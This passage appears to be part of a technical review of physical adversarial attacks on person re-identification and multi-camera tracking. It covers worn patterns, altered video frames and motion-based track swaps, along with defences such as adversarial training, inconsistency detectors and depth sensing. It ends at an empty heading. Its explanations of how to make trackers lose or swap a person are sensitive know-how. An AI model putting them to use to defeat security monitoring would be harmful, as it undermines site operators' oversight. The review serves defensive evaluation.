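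*AdvTiles* (2026) reports an average success rate of 86.2% against several person detectors and also tests finished clothing at various distances and angles. But a detector only finds people in an image, while a re-identification network matches them between cameras, so this result doesn't show that a pattern could prevent a match.

### Five wearers on a campus

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) carried out what they describe in *advPattern* as the first physical attack on re-identification. They assumed the attacker had white-box access to the model and already had pictures of the wearer from each camera's viewpoint. The attacker could not alter any recorded picture or know which ones an operator would later search.

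The team set up three cameras on campus streets and collected 10,800 pictures of 30 people. Five of them then wore printed patterns at 14 positions, roughly 5 to 10 metres from the camera. Rank-1 accuracy reportedly fell from 87.9% to 27.1%, ranging from 0% to 80% at individual positions.

The size of the drop is less clear, because the paper gives its average as 62.2% in the text and 74.3% in the table. The two figures seem to be measured from different starting points. The 14 listed scores average 25.7%, slightly less than the published 27.1%. Subtracting 25.7 from 87.9 gives 62.2, and subtracting it from 100 gives 74.3.

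The 87.9% is the model's score on the team's own dataset, before anyone wore a pattern. Judging from the table, the model scored 100% at every position for the five wearers when they did not have the pattern on, so the fairer comparison is a fall from 100% to about 26%. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), a survey, repeats the 87.9% and 27.1% without noting that they come from different tests.

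Wang and colleagues also tested evasion digitally by adding the patterns to existing pictures. The table compares the digital and filmed tests on the same model. The digital scores without a pattern are for the whole dataset, and the filmed scores without a pattern are the scores with a pattern plus the published drops.

| Measure | Digital, without pattern | Digital, with pattern | Filmed, without pattern | Filmed, with pattern |
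|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 | 87.9% | 4.2% | 100% | 25.7% |
| mAP | 78.6% | 7.3% | 86.3% | 25.2% |
| Average similarity score | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.69 |

The filmed pattern lowered the similarity score by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.40 in the digital test. Even this smaller drop reduced Rank-1 sharply, probably because the gallery contained so many other people. The digital test included 779 of them, and the filmed test seems to have used much the same gallery.

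A live tracker might have only three people in view, and a similarity of 0.69 could still be the highest among them. The 26% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a tracker would recognize the wearer at a handoff.

### What five people can show

The score at every position is a multiple of 20%, as it would be if the model either always or never recognized each of the five wearers there. The team ran 100 searches per position, but these seem to add little information beyond what one search per wearer would give.

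Small samples can make positions look more different than they are. If each wearer had a 30% chance of being recognized at some position, the model would still miss all five about 17% of the time. The pattern worked worst at two positions, where the model recognized three or four of the five wearers. Wang and colleagues attribute this to distance and a wide angle, but the farthest position and the one with the widest angle both had lower Rank-1 scores than those two.

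The team also compared each wearer with and without the pattern but don't report a comparison with ordinary printed clothing, so the test can't separate the effect of this design from that of any large print. An ordinary print would probably have made the wearer easier to match, but the experiment doesn't confirm that. *PapMOT* does include this kind of control. Boards that were plain white, plain black or printed with an ordinary photograph didn't affect its tracker.

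In the impersonation test, a second model ranked the chosen target first in 47.1% of searches on average, ranging from 0% to 80% across the positions. In the digital version, the figure was 78.4% for targets from the team's own dataset and 68.7% for targets from Market-1501. These rates also depend on the target's pictures being in the gallery, because the system can only return pictures it has stored.

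Both models are well out of date. They scored 77.8% and 74.5% on Market-1501 without an attack, while the 2026 method by Zhang and colleagues scores 96.5%. A newer model might resist the patterns better, but the digital attack on CLIP-ReID shows that higher accuracy without an attack doesn't guarantee it.

Wang and colleagues left black-box attacks to future work, so their filmed result applies to an attacker who has a copy of the model. Digital attacks often transfer to other models, but the result doesn't show whether a printed pattern would.

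The pattern was made to look like an ordinary decoration so that it would not arouse suspicion, but the paper reports no test of whether people noticed it. At a site where everyone wears the same overalls, any printed design would stand out and give an operator something easy to follow from screen to screen.

### Matching visible and infrared pictures

Five years later, Su, Li and Gong (2024) knew of only one earlier physical attack on re-identification, *advPattern*. In *Generative Adversarial Patches for Physical Attacks on Cross-Modal Pedestrian Re-Identification*, they attack models that match visible-light pictures with infrared ones. The attack is black-box because they prepared the patterns without any feedback from the models they tested.

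Most of their results are digital. On SYSU-MM01, a benchmark for this kind of matching, the attack reduced the Rank-1 accuracy of the AGW model from 47.5% to 1.1% and that of a stronger model, DEEN, from 74.7% to 1.5%. Both scores are little better than chance, since picking one of the 95 people in the test set at random would be right about 1% of the time.

In the digital tests, the researchers added the pattern only to the visible-light pictures. In real use, infrared cameras would also film the clothing, and a print may look quite different in infrared or hardly show up at all. A filmed test is therefore especially important for this attack.

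Su and colleagues made adversarial clothes and photographed three people in them indoors and outdoors, from different distances and angles. The gallery held 20 people, 14 of them from SYSU-MM01. Without the adversarial clothes, AGW ranked the right person first in 70% to 85% of searches and always in the top five. With them, it never ranked the right person first, and placed that person in the top five in only 5% to 15% of searches.

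These scores are worse than chance. If everybody in the gallery had the same number of pictures, a random order would put the right person first 5% of the time and in the top five 25% of the time. The pattern may have made the system rate the wearer's pictures as less similar to each other, but the test was so small that a few unusual pictures could have had a large effect. Each wearer had five visible and five infrared pictures to search with, so the 20 tests in each direction must have reused some of them.

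The description also leaves unclear whether the query and the gallery always showed a wearer in the same clothes. If they didn't, an ordinary change of clothes could explain part of the drop. As with *advPattern*, there was no comparison with similar clothing that lacked the special design, which matters here because the garments were camouflage-style.

The filmed test used only one model, AGW, which limits the result further. Of the four models in the digital tests, AGW had the lowest normal score on SYSU-MM01. The team had trained it on a different dataset, RegDB, so most of the gallery came from cameras it had not seen in training. A newly installed system would have a similar problem, but the test does not measure how a stronger model would do.

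### A 2026 patch that exists only on screen

*AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, from March 2026, presents a network that generates patches for evasion and impersonation. Although the title refers to facial re-identification, the researchers tested evasion on pictures of pedestrians. They pasted the patches onto the query images instead of having people wear printed ones, and they list physical deployment as future work.

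In a white-box test on Market-1501, the patch reduced mAP from 90% to 0.4%. On a model that the generator had not trained against, it reduced mAP from 72% to 0.4% and Rank-1 from 97% to 5%.

The researchers consider these patches hard to print and likely to attract attention, so they also made natural-looking ones. In the white-box test, these were almost as damaging, reducing mAP to 5% and Rank-1 from 100% to 9.2%. Against the unfamiliar model, they left mAP at 43% and Rank-1 at 87%, so an attacker without a copy of the model could rarely use them to change the top-ranked match.

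Like most digital tests, this one also alters only the query picture. It therefore avoids the main problem a worn pattern has to overcome, which is that the pattern appears in both pictures when its wearer passes two cameras.

The study used a random patch as a control. Rank-1 stayed at 98% in the white-box test and 96% in the black-box test with this patch, so covering part of the picture doesn't by itself explain the drop. The 27% impersonation figure comes from a face recognition model run on pictures of celebrities, so it isn't evidence about matching whole bodies between cameras.

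### Carried objects and tampered models

Another kind of physical attack begins before the system is installed. *DiffPhysBA* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that an attacker has slipped altered pictures into the training data. The resulting model works normally until someone carries a certain everyday object, and then it mistakes that person for a chosen target.

In real-world tests on six types of model trained on tampered Market-1501 data, the attack succeeded 69% to 94% of the time. The pictures were hard to match even for untampered models of the same types, which ranked the right person in the top ten in only 15% to 61% of searches. The tests show that a physical object can reliably affect re-identification when the attacker has corrupted the model, but they don't show that a worn pattern can defeat an untampered one.

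### The missing test of a whole tracker

None of these experiments tested a complete multi-camera tracker. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* defines human tracking as following people within a single camera's view and treats re-identification separately. It describes only one worn attack on re-identification, *advPattern*.

Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, set out five stages of testing:

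1. digital tests
2. physical tests in a laboratory
3. changes of distance and camera
4. tracking over time
5. combined visible and thermal cameras

They find that most papers cover only the early stages. *advPattern* reaches the third stage because it varied distance and angle and used three cameras. The infrared study adds a second kind of camera but does not test tracking over time.

Tracking over time could help the defender. Each search in *advPattern* started from one picture at one position, but a person walking through a camera's view passes through several. If a tracker sees the wearer at four positions and has an independent 26% chance of a correct match at each, it gets at least one correct match about 70% of the time. If it instead misses the same wearers at all four positions, the figure stays at 26%. Even with independent chances, the tracker might accept a wrong match before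 it reaches the right one.

The tests also gave the models no information about place and time. Fauzan and colleagues measured how much this information helps under normal conditions. Their appearance model ranked the wrong person first in 5.7% of searches (a Rank-1 of 94.3%). Adding camera and time records corrected the top match in 4.2% of searches and made it wrong in 0.1%. That would remove roughly three quarters of the errors, although part of the gain may come from the scoring quirk described earlier.

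The records helped more when the appearance model was weaker. They added 5.6 points of mAP to a model that scored 86.2%, and 11.9 points to one that scored 70.5%. They might also make up for some of the accuracy lost to a worn pattern. But Fauzan and colleagues did not test any attack, and a pattern may cause consistent mistakes, unlike the ordinary ones a weak model makes.

A test of a whole tracker would also need to account for ordinary failures. ReWorld-Track lost about one handoff in six on MTMMC when nobody was trying to evade it. At that rate, five wearers making one handoff each would produce about one failure even if the pattern had no effect. To measure the pattern's effect, researchers would need many more handoffs and would need the same people to walk the same routes in ordinary printed clothes.

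## Can a tracker be made to follow the wrong person?

Researchers have made trackers follow the wrong person by attacking association, the step that assigns new detections to existing tracks. The tracker swaps the identity numbers of two people in view, and the swap can persist after the disturbance ends. Clothing patterns designed for impersonation have to make images of the wearer match images of someone else, but a tracker can swap two tracks without either person looking different to a human.

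Three attacks have made a tracker follow the wrong person. Two alter the video, and the third relies only on how a person moves. All three tests took place within a single camera's view.

### Why association is a separate weak point

Trackers are designed to handle short gaps in detection. When someone walks behind a pillar, the software keeps their track in memory, often for about 30 frames, and resumes it when they reappear. Briefly hiding a person from the detector therefore has little lasting effect. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that an attack on detection must succeed at least 98% of the time over 60 consecutive frames to affect the tracker.

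A wrong assignment leaves no gap to repair. Suppose track 1 belongs to person A and track 2 to person B, and let *s* be the overlap between a track's predicted box and a new detection. The Hungarian algorithm picks the pairing with the highest total, so the tracks swap whenever

$$s(1,B) + s(2,A) > s(1,A) + s(2,B)$$

While A and B are far apart, the wrong pairings score zero and a small disturbance can't change the outcome. When they pass close together, the correct pairings might score 0.60 each and the wrong ones 0.50. If the correct scores then fall to 0.52 and the wrong ones rise to 0.55, the wrong pairings win with a total of 1.10 against 1.04.

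The tracker then updates its memory with the wrong person. Many trackers store a running average of a track's appearance, where *f* is the embedding of the newly matched detection and α sets how slowly the memory changes:

$$e_{\text{new}} = \alpha\, e_{\text{old}} + (1-\alpha)\, f$$

If α is 0.9, A's share of track 1's memory falls below half after seven frames on B, because 0.9<sup>7</sup> is about 0.48. After 30 frames it is about 4%. The track also has B's position and speed, so B is now the best match for A's old number on every measure.

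### Swapping two tracks that cross

In *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2021) altered a few video frames when two people overlapped. The changes shifted the detections so that each person fitted the other's track better. The attack is digital and white-box, so the attacker needs the tracker's model and control of the video.

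They tested FairMOT, which compares position and appearance, and ByteTrack, which used position alone. The last column gives the success rate of a different attack, which tried to hide the person from ByteTrack's detector.

| Test videos | Tracklet-Switch on FairMOT | Tracklet-Switch on ByteTrack | Hiding the person from ByteTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2DMOT15 | 93.3% | 89.9% | 85.1% |
| MOT17 | 91.0% | 91.1% | 70.4% |
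| MOT20, very crowded | 96.5% | 94.8% | 61.9% |

Tracklet-Switch needed between 3.5 and 4.7 altered frames on average, less than 0.2 seconds of video at 25 frames per second. Random noise broke the track in fewer than 15% of cases. The paper's headline figure of over 95% applies only to FairMOT on the crowded videos.

These rates cover only people who already overlapped somebody else, who made up about 80% of the people in most of the videos and 90% in the crowded ones. People would overlap far less often on a quiet perimeter. Lin and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the person's detections no longer belonged to the original track, even if the person had received a new number rather than swapped with someone else.

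In the main example, altering two frames made the two people swap ID numbers, and they stayed swapped until the end of the video. Measurements show that the swap lasted because, after the attack, the appearance stored for the first track was closer to the second person than to the first, and it stayed that way.

Comparing people's appearance did little to protect FairMOT. A version of the attack that targeted only the detections still succeeded 90% to 94% of the time. Even in the unaltered example, the appearance scores briefly favoured the wrong person while the two people overlapped, probably because each box contained part of the other person.

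Lin and colleagues note that offline trackers, which process a recording afterwards, can recover from wrong matches, but that comes too late for live tracking.

### Corrupting the stored appearance

Some trackers store each track's recent embeddings in a feature bank. In *BankTweak*, Shin, Kang and colleagues (2024) altered five frames so that the tracker stored misleading embeddings and swapped two people's track numbers. This attack is also digital and white-box, requiring knowledge of both the detector and the network that computes the embeddings.

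The table shows the results on MOT17 for three trackers that used the same detector.

| Tracker | IDF1 before | IDF1 after | Identity switches before | Identity switches after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSORT | 79.8 | 58.0 | 173 | 877 |
| StrongSORT | 75.4 | 61.8 | 111 | 712 |
| MOTDT | 71.8 | 57.8 | 326 | 937 |

The scores exclude the altered frames, so the damage comes from mistakes that continued after the video returned to normal. However, the test shows this only over a short time, because Shin and colleagues cut the videos into 30-frame segments that each ended 11 frames after the attack.

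The effect also depends on the rest of the system. With three other detectors, IDF1 fell by 0.8 to 13.4 points. The scores in the table come from trackers that allowed matches at any distance. That setting weakens older attacks, which work by displacing a person's box, but makes BankTweak more effective.

BankTweak leaves the number of detections almost unchanged, so a simple count would not reveal it. A count could reveal an older attack that Shin and colleagues used for comparison, which surrounds its target with false detections. BankTweak needs at least two people in view because it works by swapping their ID numbers.

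Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, call BankTweak impractical because, they say, the attacker must inject noise directly into the extracted features. Shin and colleagues actually add the noise to the image, which requires less access. The attacker still needs control of the video and a copy of both networks, which are demanding requirements.

Bouzidi and colleagues studied newer trackers in which one neural network both detects people and matches them across frames, carrying a state for each person from frame to frame. These trackers are vulnerable too. On MOT20, a digital attack on the memory of one of them, MeMOTR, lowered its HOTA from 69.6 to 37.7.

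In another example, an attack on a single frame made the same tracker drop everyone, and it didn't start new tracks until 15 frames later. An operator could see that failure on the screen, but a swap is harder to notice because each person still has an ID number.

### Exploiting motion prediction

In AdvTraj, an attack by Wang and colleagues, a person the system is already tracking tries to pass their ID number to someone else by moving in a way the software predicts badly. The attacker does not alter the video. Most of the trackers the team tested forecast each person's next position by assuming steady movement, so a large enough error near the other person can make the wrong match score better than the right one.

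The attacker has to know where the camera is and be able to see the other person. The simulated attacker was a computer-controlled walker that calculated its path as it went, using a full model of the tracker SORT. It succeeded against SORT in all 100 runs of each of three scenarios. The same paths also worked against five other trackers in 74% to 93% of runs in the surveillance scenario and 45% to 85% in two driving scenarios.

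Swaps were easier in the simulation because the attacker and the other person looked exactly alike and the simulator gave the trackers perfect bounding boxes.

Members of the team then tried the attack in person, without knowing which tracker would process the footage. The table gives the results for the surveillance scenario, which they filmed from a rooftop. The figures in brackets are how often numbers passed to the wrong person when two people crossed paths without an attack.

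| Tracker | Compares appearance | Simulation | Filmed, similar clothes | Filmed, different clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | No | 100% (0%) | 30% (8%) | 32.5% (6%) |
| ByteTrack | No | 89% (0%) | 40% (12%) | 30% (8%) |
| OC-SORT | No | 92% (0%) | 27.5% (6%) | 32.5% (6%) |
| Deep OC-SORT | Yes | 93% (0%) | 45% (14%) | 22.5% (10%) |
| BoT-SORT | Yes | 74% (0%) | 6.5% (4%) | 5% (2%) |
| StrongSORT | Yes | 84% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |

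The highest published success rate, 45%, comes from one tracker, which already made the same mistake in 14% of ordinary crossings. If the 45% means 18 successes in 40 trials, its 95% confidence interval is about 31% to 60%. The interval for the 14%, from 50 crossings, is about 7% to 26%, so the attack very probably had a real effect on this tracker.

The filmed trials also used a looser definition of success. In simulation, the two numbers had to swap and stay swapped, but on film only one of them had to end up on the wrong person.

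The 45% maximum excludes DeepSORT, which Wang and colleagues discuss separately. The attack succeeded against DeepSORT 50% to 75% of the time, but the tracker also gave ID numbers to the wrong person in 22.5% to 40% of crossings without an attack. DeepSORT matches people mainly by appearance and uses motion only to rule out unlikely matches, so it can confuse people who overlap.

StrongSORT's failure rate fell from 84% in simulation to 0% on film, but this does not prove that it is safe, because the human attackers had less precise control than the simulated one and the two people no longer looked identical. In one driving scenario, StrongSORT did fail in 15% of the filmed trials with similar clothes.

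The printed board in *PapMOT*, mentioned in the previous section, is another physical attack on association. It produces a false detection that can take over the number the tracker assigned to a nearby person.

Wang and colleagues propose several countermeasures against AdvTraj:

- Depth information from several cameras or from lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, would help separate people whose boxes overlap in a flat image.
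- Motion models that don't assume steady movement might predict unusual paths better. StrongSORT's adaptive motion model may have helped it in the filmed trials, but it was also the slowest tracker in the comparison.
- Designers could tune the motion model on hostile movement, at the risk of more mistakes when everybody is moving normally.
- Comparing appearance reduces the influence of motion, provided the tracker doesn't store pictures that contain parts of two people.

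They did not test these measures one by one, so the trials don't show how much each would help.

### A lost track and a transferred track

The system can report a lost track. No detection matches the person, so the software marks the track as lost and an operator knows to search. A transferred track still has a number, a box and a smooth path, but it follows somebody else. Lin and colleagues note that after their attack, the tracker keeps following the wrong person with no sign of an error.

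A transferred track can score better than a lost one on common metrics. Suppose A and B are both in view for 100 frames, and tracking goes wrong after frame 40.

| What happens | MOTA | IDF1 |
|---|---|---|
| The system loses A for the remaining 60 frames | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| A and B exchange numbers for the remaining 60 frames | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| A and B exchange numbers for five frames, then recover | 0.98 | 0.95 |

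MOTA is highest for the permanent exchange, higher even than for the five-frame exchange, because swapping back counts as two more identity switches. *OmniGlimpse* (2026) cautions that the standard count of identity switches does not measure how many frames have the wrong identity. IDF1 handles this example better because it is lowest for the permanent exchange.

Tracking errors that occur without an attack are often short. In the examples that *Online Multi-Camera 3D Tracking via ID Prediction over Recurrent Sparse Queries* (2026) examines, identity errors between people were brief and occurred when two paths came close together and then separated. *FC-Track* (2026) measures how many frames each error lasts before the tracker recovers or the track ends. This measure would also be useful for reporting attacks, but the three attack papers don't include it.

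A tracker's internal state may show signs of an identity switch before it happens. *Calibrating Track-Query Updates at Test Time for Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) found that the stored representation of a person changed more abruptly in the frames before a switch than at other times. The videos showed dancers and athletes and involved no attack, so it is unclear whether a deliberate swap would cause the same change. The change would also have to be detected early, because a swapped track becomes consistent again once its memory has filled with data from the new person.

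### What a swap would do at the next handoff

None of the three teams tested what happens when a swapped track reaches another camera. Lin and colleagues only suggest that their attack could extend to multi-camera tracking. The following steps are therefore an inference from how such systems work. They use an invented case in which an operator is following person A under number 7, while person B has number 12.

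1. A and B exchange numbers in the first view. Number 7 is now on B, and its memory fills with pictures of B.
2. B leaves through one door and A through another. The system forecasts where number 7 should reappear from B's exit, time and speed.
3. B enters the next view where the system expects number 7, and looks like the stored pictures. As in the earlier example of two workers in matching overalls, the likeness is strong enough for the system to accept the match.
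4. A enters a different view and receives number 12 with similar confidence. The system has no unmatched track to report, so the operator gets no prompt to look for A.
5. Each later handoff that correctly follows B takes number 7 further from A.

Better re-identification alone would not correct this error. It would make the system follow B more reliably, because every comparison after the swap starts from B's pictures.

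The result could differ if the system still holds enough pictures of A. The vehicle tracker in *Edge Assisted Multi-Camera Vehicle Tracking Framework for Real-Time and Scalable Deployment* averages the embeddings from a whole tracklet before matching it across cameras. Suppose a person tracker did the same, A's and B's embeddings had a cosine similarity of zero, and 60% of number 7's tracklet showed A. The average would have a similarity of 0.83 with A and 0.55 with B. The system might then reject B at the next camera and report number 7 as lost, which would at least alert the operator. If only 30% of the tracklet showed A, the similarity would be 0.39 with A and 0.92 with B, and the system would probably accept B.

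Once a tracker has mixed two identities in its memory, the error is hard to repair. The same vehicle-tracking paper sets strict limits on joining broken tracklets, on the grounds that a wrong merge irreversibly corrupts the identity history, while leaving two tracklets separate does less harm. *SAM3Dual* (2026), which follows objects through long videos, reports a related failure, where the stored appearance attaches to a similar object nearby, and concludes that storing an object's appearance is not the same as preserving its identity.

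Checking a handoff after the fact may not help either. The system that Voihanski and colleagues built for shops sends each track's recent positions and embeddings to the neighbouring zone. It treats the match as provisional and reverses it if another identity fits better over time. After a complete swap, the recent history would be B's and the person arriving would be B, so the check would probably confirm the match.

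Overlapping cameras improve the chance of catching the error, because a swap in one view may not happen in the others. When local numbers don't stay grouped as expected, Le and colleagues' system can use appearance to split off a detection that doesn't belong. If three cameras saw A and B, and only one swapped their numbers, the other two would still link number 7 to A. If only one camera covers the crossing, the system has no second view to compare.

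## Which defences keep the track, and what do they cost?

Developers can train a re-identification network to resist altered images, but this usually makes it worse at recognizing people who are not attacking it. The tests described below covered only changes to image data. Other sensors can keep a track going when an attack fools the network, because they measure something other than a person's appearance in colour. Operators can catch some of the remaining errors if the system prompts them to check at the right moments.

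### Training on attacked images

The main way to harden a network is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network throughout its training and correct it each time. This is a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\;\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta;\, x', y)\Bigr]$$

Here *x* is a picture of person *y*, *x′* is an altered version within the limit ε, and *L* is the training loss of a network with parameters θ. The inner step searches for the alteration that raises the loss most. The outer step adjusts the network to lower the loss on that altered picture. The two steps alternate because each adjustment changes which alterations raise the loss.

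The method is well established for classifiers. *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) explains why re-identification is harder to protect. The system needs only the embeddings, so developers remove the network's final classification layer before use, which also removes some of the protection. To show this, the researchers hardened an ordinary image classifier and then retrained only its last layer on unaltered pictures. Accuracy on normal pictures rose slightly, while accuracy under attack fell by about three points.

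A defence for a re-identification network also has to work for people who were not in the training data, and possibly against types of attack that were not in it.

The team's "dual-invariant" defence first generates extra pictures of people who have few pictures or appear mostly on one camera. During training, a second network is trained to distinguish the embeddings of altered pictures from those of normal ones, while the re-identification network is trained to make them indistinguishable. The training also favours changes to the re-identification network that improve its results on people left out of that training step.

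The table gives Rank-1 accuracy on Market-1501 for a ResNet-50 network under two white-box attacks. Attack A pushes each query towards the person it least resembles, and attack B pushes it away from its unaltered version.

| Defence | No attack | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Filtering the picture before matching | 90.1% | 2.1% | 10.2% |
| Training on attacked pictures prepared in advance | 91.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
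| Standard adversarial training | 88.2% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| DAS, a 2024 method | 88.4% | 24.9% | 49.1% |
| Dual-invariant defence | 88.2% | 55.2% | 72.6% |

Zhou and colleagues' additions account for only about three points of the rise from 18.1% to 55.2%. The comparison figures in their table come from the 2024 paper on DAS. When they ran basic adversarial training themselves, using attack A, it already reached 52.3%. Much of the rest of the rise probably comes from differences in how the two teams trained their networks.

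### What hardening costs

A fall in Rank-1 from 92.0% to 88.2% raises the share of wrong top matches from 8.0% to 11.8%, an increase of nearly half. If every error mattered equally, hardening would reduce total errors only when attackers altered more than about 6.5% of queries.

Hardening lowers normal accuracy much more on MSMT17, the larger dataset. Normal Rank-1 fell from 76.6% to 49.8%, while Rank-1 under attack A rose from 0.2% to 26.7%. Attackers would have to alter about half of all queries before hardening improved overall Rank-1. A guarded site should see attacks far less often than that, so hardening makes sense there only if an error during an attack does much more harm than an ordinary one.

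Hardening worked better against attackers who had no copy of the hardened network. When Zhou and colleagues prepared attacks on six ordinary networks and used them against the hardened one, its Rank-1 accuracy on Market-1501 stayed between 84% and 87%. These were standard white-box attacks, so an attack designed to transfer between models might do more damage.

Protection also weakened on unfamiliar cameras. A network hardened on Market-1501 and tested on DukeMTMC had a Rank-1 accuracy of 34.7% without an attack and 12.9% under attack A. A new site using a public hardened model could face a similar drop.

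Training took about 26 times as long as usual. At the published rates, 120 passes through Market-1501 would take 18 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 41 minutes for an ordinary network. An 18-hour run is practical, though a site would need one every time it retrained.

An earlier defence shows that such protection can be narrow. *Towards Robust Person Re-identification by Defending Against Universal Attackers* (Yang, Weng and colleagues, 2022) presents both an attack and a defence. The attack shifts a picture's colours, much as a change of camera does, and adds a fixed pattern. Training against it, with the help of computer-generated people, raised Rank-1 under attack on Market-1501 from 0.1% to 43.1% with no loss on normal pictures. On DukeMTMC, normal Rank-1 fell from 80.9% to 73.2%. With pixel changes 50% larger than those used in training, Rank-1 under attack on Market-1501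 was only 4.5%.

Neither team tested patterns that a person wears. Both trained against faint changes spread over the whole picture, but a printed pattern strongly changes one part of it, so the protection may not carry over. Yang and colleagues note that a change of clothes can count as a physical attack, but that it differs so much from faint changes that conclusions about them may not apply.

Tests against adaptive attackers, who design their attacks around the defence, were also limited. Zhou and colleagues gave the attacker the hardened network's parameters, which is the most important advantage, but used standard attacks. Yang and colleagues seem to have prepared their attacks on ordinary networks, so the 43.1% may make the defence look stronger than it would be against an attacker who has the hardened network.

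### Alarms for inconsistent matches

A site can also leave the network unchanged and raise an alarm when its results look odd. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) found in *Multi-Expert Adversarial Attack Detection in Person Re-identification Using Context Inconsistency* that an attacked query tends to return pictures of several different people. Their detector checks how closely the 15 top-ranked pictures resemble the query, how closely they resemble each other, and whether several different networks return the same ones.

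On Market-1501, the detector correctly classified 98.5% of pictures against the 2020 mis-ranking attack and 99.6% against clothing patterns made by *advPattern*. However, the team pasted the patterns onto the pictures instead of printing them. A detector trained on one kind of attack also recognized others with an accuracy of about 94% or more.

The team also tested adaptive attackers. An attack designed to make the results look tidy lowered accuracy by 1.3 points when the attacker knew only the main network, and by 3.5 points when the attacker knew all of them. A harder attack, which had to make every network return the same wrong person, succeeded with only 211 of 3,368 pictures. The detector caught 88.6% of those, so about 24 got past both the networks and the detector.

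False alarms are a bigger concern. Half of the test pictures were attacks, a far higher share than in normal use. If the 1.5% error rate applied equally to normal pictures, a site with 1,000 handoffs a day would get about 15 false alarms daily, perhaps for years before a real attack. Using four networks also takes more computing than using one, but one network alone reached 95.2% accuracy, which would mean about 48 false alarms a day on the same assumption.

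The detector might produce even more false alarms in a live tracker, because a search for someone who has changed clothes, or who has no earlier pictures in the gallery, could also return pictures of many different people. It might miss a worn pattern, because the pattern also appears in the wearer's stored pictures, and those might match each other closely.

An identity swap would probably pass this check, because the pictures after the swap consistently show the wrong person. To detect a swap, a tracker could flag a track that reaches the next camera sooner than a person could walk there, or one whose latest pictures no longer resemble the first. The second rule would also flag anyone who took off a coat, so it is better used to prompt a human check than to end a track automatically.

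### Adding other evidence

Additional sensors help most when their errors are unrelated to the camera's. In the matching formula from the first section, the likelihood ratios of independent evidence multiply. In an earlier example, a tracked person had a prior of 0.9 and an attack had lowered the ratio to 0.1. This gave a weight of 0.47, so the system kept waiting. If a depth sensor matched the person's build and gave a ratio of 5, the combined ratio would be 0.5 and the weight 0.82, enough to accept the match at a threshold of 0.7.

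Multiplying ratios is dangerous when the sources share a weakness. Suppose a stranger in matching overalls has a prior of 0.02 and a ratio of 8, which gives a weight of 0.14. If three colour-based networks all responded to the overalls and the system treated them as independent, the combined ratio would be 512 and the weight would rise to 0.91. The system would then accept the stranger, even though the extra networks had added no information.

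The table compares the main options. None of these combinations has a published test against attacks on a whole track, so the comparison is based on how the sensors work and on tests described earlier, except for the depth and radar results below.

| Evidence | What it adds | Weaknesses it shares with a single colour camera | False alarms, cost and privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping colour views | Matching by position, which depends less on clothing | Darkness, blocked views and missed detections | More cameras and more footage of everyone |
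| Travel-time checks | A way to rule out people who appear too soon or in the wrong place | A swap that happened before the person left the view | Cheap, but unusual walking speeds cause false alarms; needs records of movements |
| Depth sensing | Height and body shape, without colour or print | Blocked views and people with similar builds | Extra sensors; less revealing than colour pictures, but still traceable to a person |
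| Thermal sensing | Images without visible light | Blocked views, and some reliance on clothing | Extra cameras and another record of people's movements |
| Radar | Position and movement in the dark | Difficulty separating people who are close together | Many nuisance alarms unless software filters them; reveals little about identity |
| Access badges | A named identity at a known door | None directly, but a badge shows where the badge is, and an outsider has none | Cheap where readers exist; creates a named record of staff movements |

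Overlapping camera views have the best published tracking results of these options. In the supermarket test, there were two identity switches in 137 zone crossings. Overlap may also reveal a swap that happened in only one view. But covering a large site this way takes many more cameras, so it may be practical only around the most important areas.

Badges can correct a track as well as start one. If the system has assigned a track to a worker whose badge has just opened a door in another building, either the track is assigned to the wrong person or someone else is using the badge. Badge records would also let an employer reconstruct how staff spend their day, so a site needs to limit who can see the records and how long it keeps them.

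### Recognizing people from depth

Depth cameras record only distance, so a flat print should hardly show up in their images. In a 2026 competition on identifying people from overhead depth images, *MINER* achieved the depth-only Rank-1 of 97.2% mentioned earlier and scored 91.5% at matching colour images with depth images. Such matching could let a system keep tracking someone who moves from a colour camera's view into an area with only depth sensors.

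Those scores placed second and third. *ICPR 2026 Competition on Privacy-Preserving Person Re-Identification* (Delécluse, Wannous and Guimas, 2026) lists winning scores of 98.9% and 99.8%. Most entries did far worse. The average was 47.1% for depth alone and 30.4% for colour to depth, with medians of 30.6% and 8.8%. Colour alone averaged 85.7%, so depth is much harder to use well.

The test was also small, with at most 24 people. The dataset has 86, and *IIT Patna at "ICPR 2026 TVRID Competition on Privacy-Preserving Person Re-Identification"* (2026), a paper on one of the entries, reports that 62 were used for training. Height alone could separate many of the remaining 24, but it would be much less useful among several hundred employees.

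Each person walked a short path that included a stepladder, passing under four cameras in about 15 seconds without changing clothes. Bulky clothing and bags therefore kept the same shape. The organizers supplied pictures already cropped around each person, and nobody tried to fool the system. The results show that depth can identify people over a short route, but they don't measure a handoff across a dark yard.

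Depth pictures reveal less than colour ones, but the colour-to-depth scores weaken the case that depth pictures are anonymous, because someone with colour pictures of a person could use them to find that person in the depth recordings. Delécluse and colleagues conclude that depth improves privacy without guaranteeing it.

Lidar is an option outdoors. *Sandia and Aeva evaluate intrusion detection system* (Nuclear News, 2025) reports that Sandia had completed an initial evaluation of a lidar for detecting intruders at the perimeter, and planned to test it at a reactor site. The lidar measures the speed and direction of the points it detects.

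### Combining radar and video

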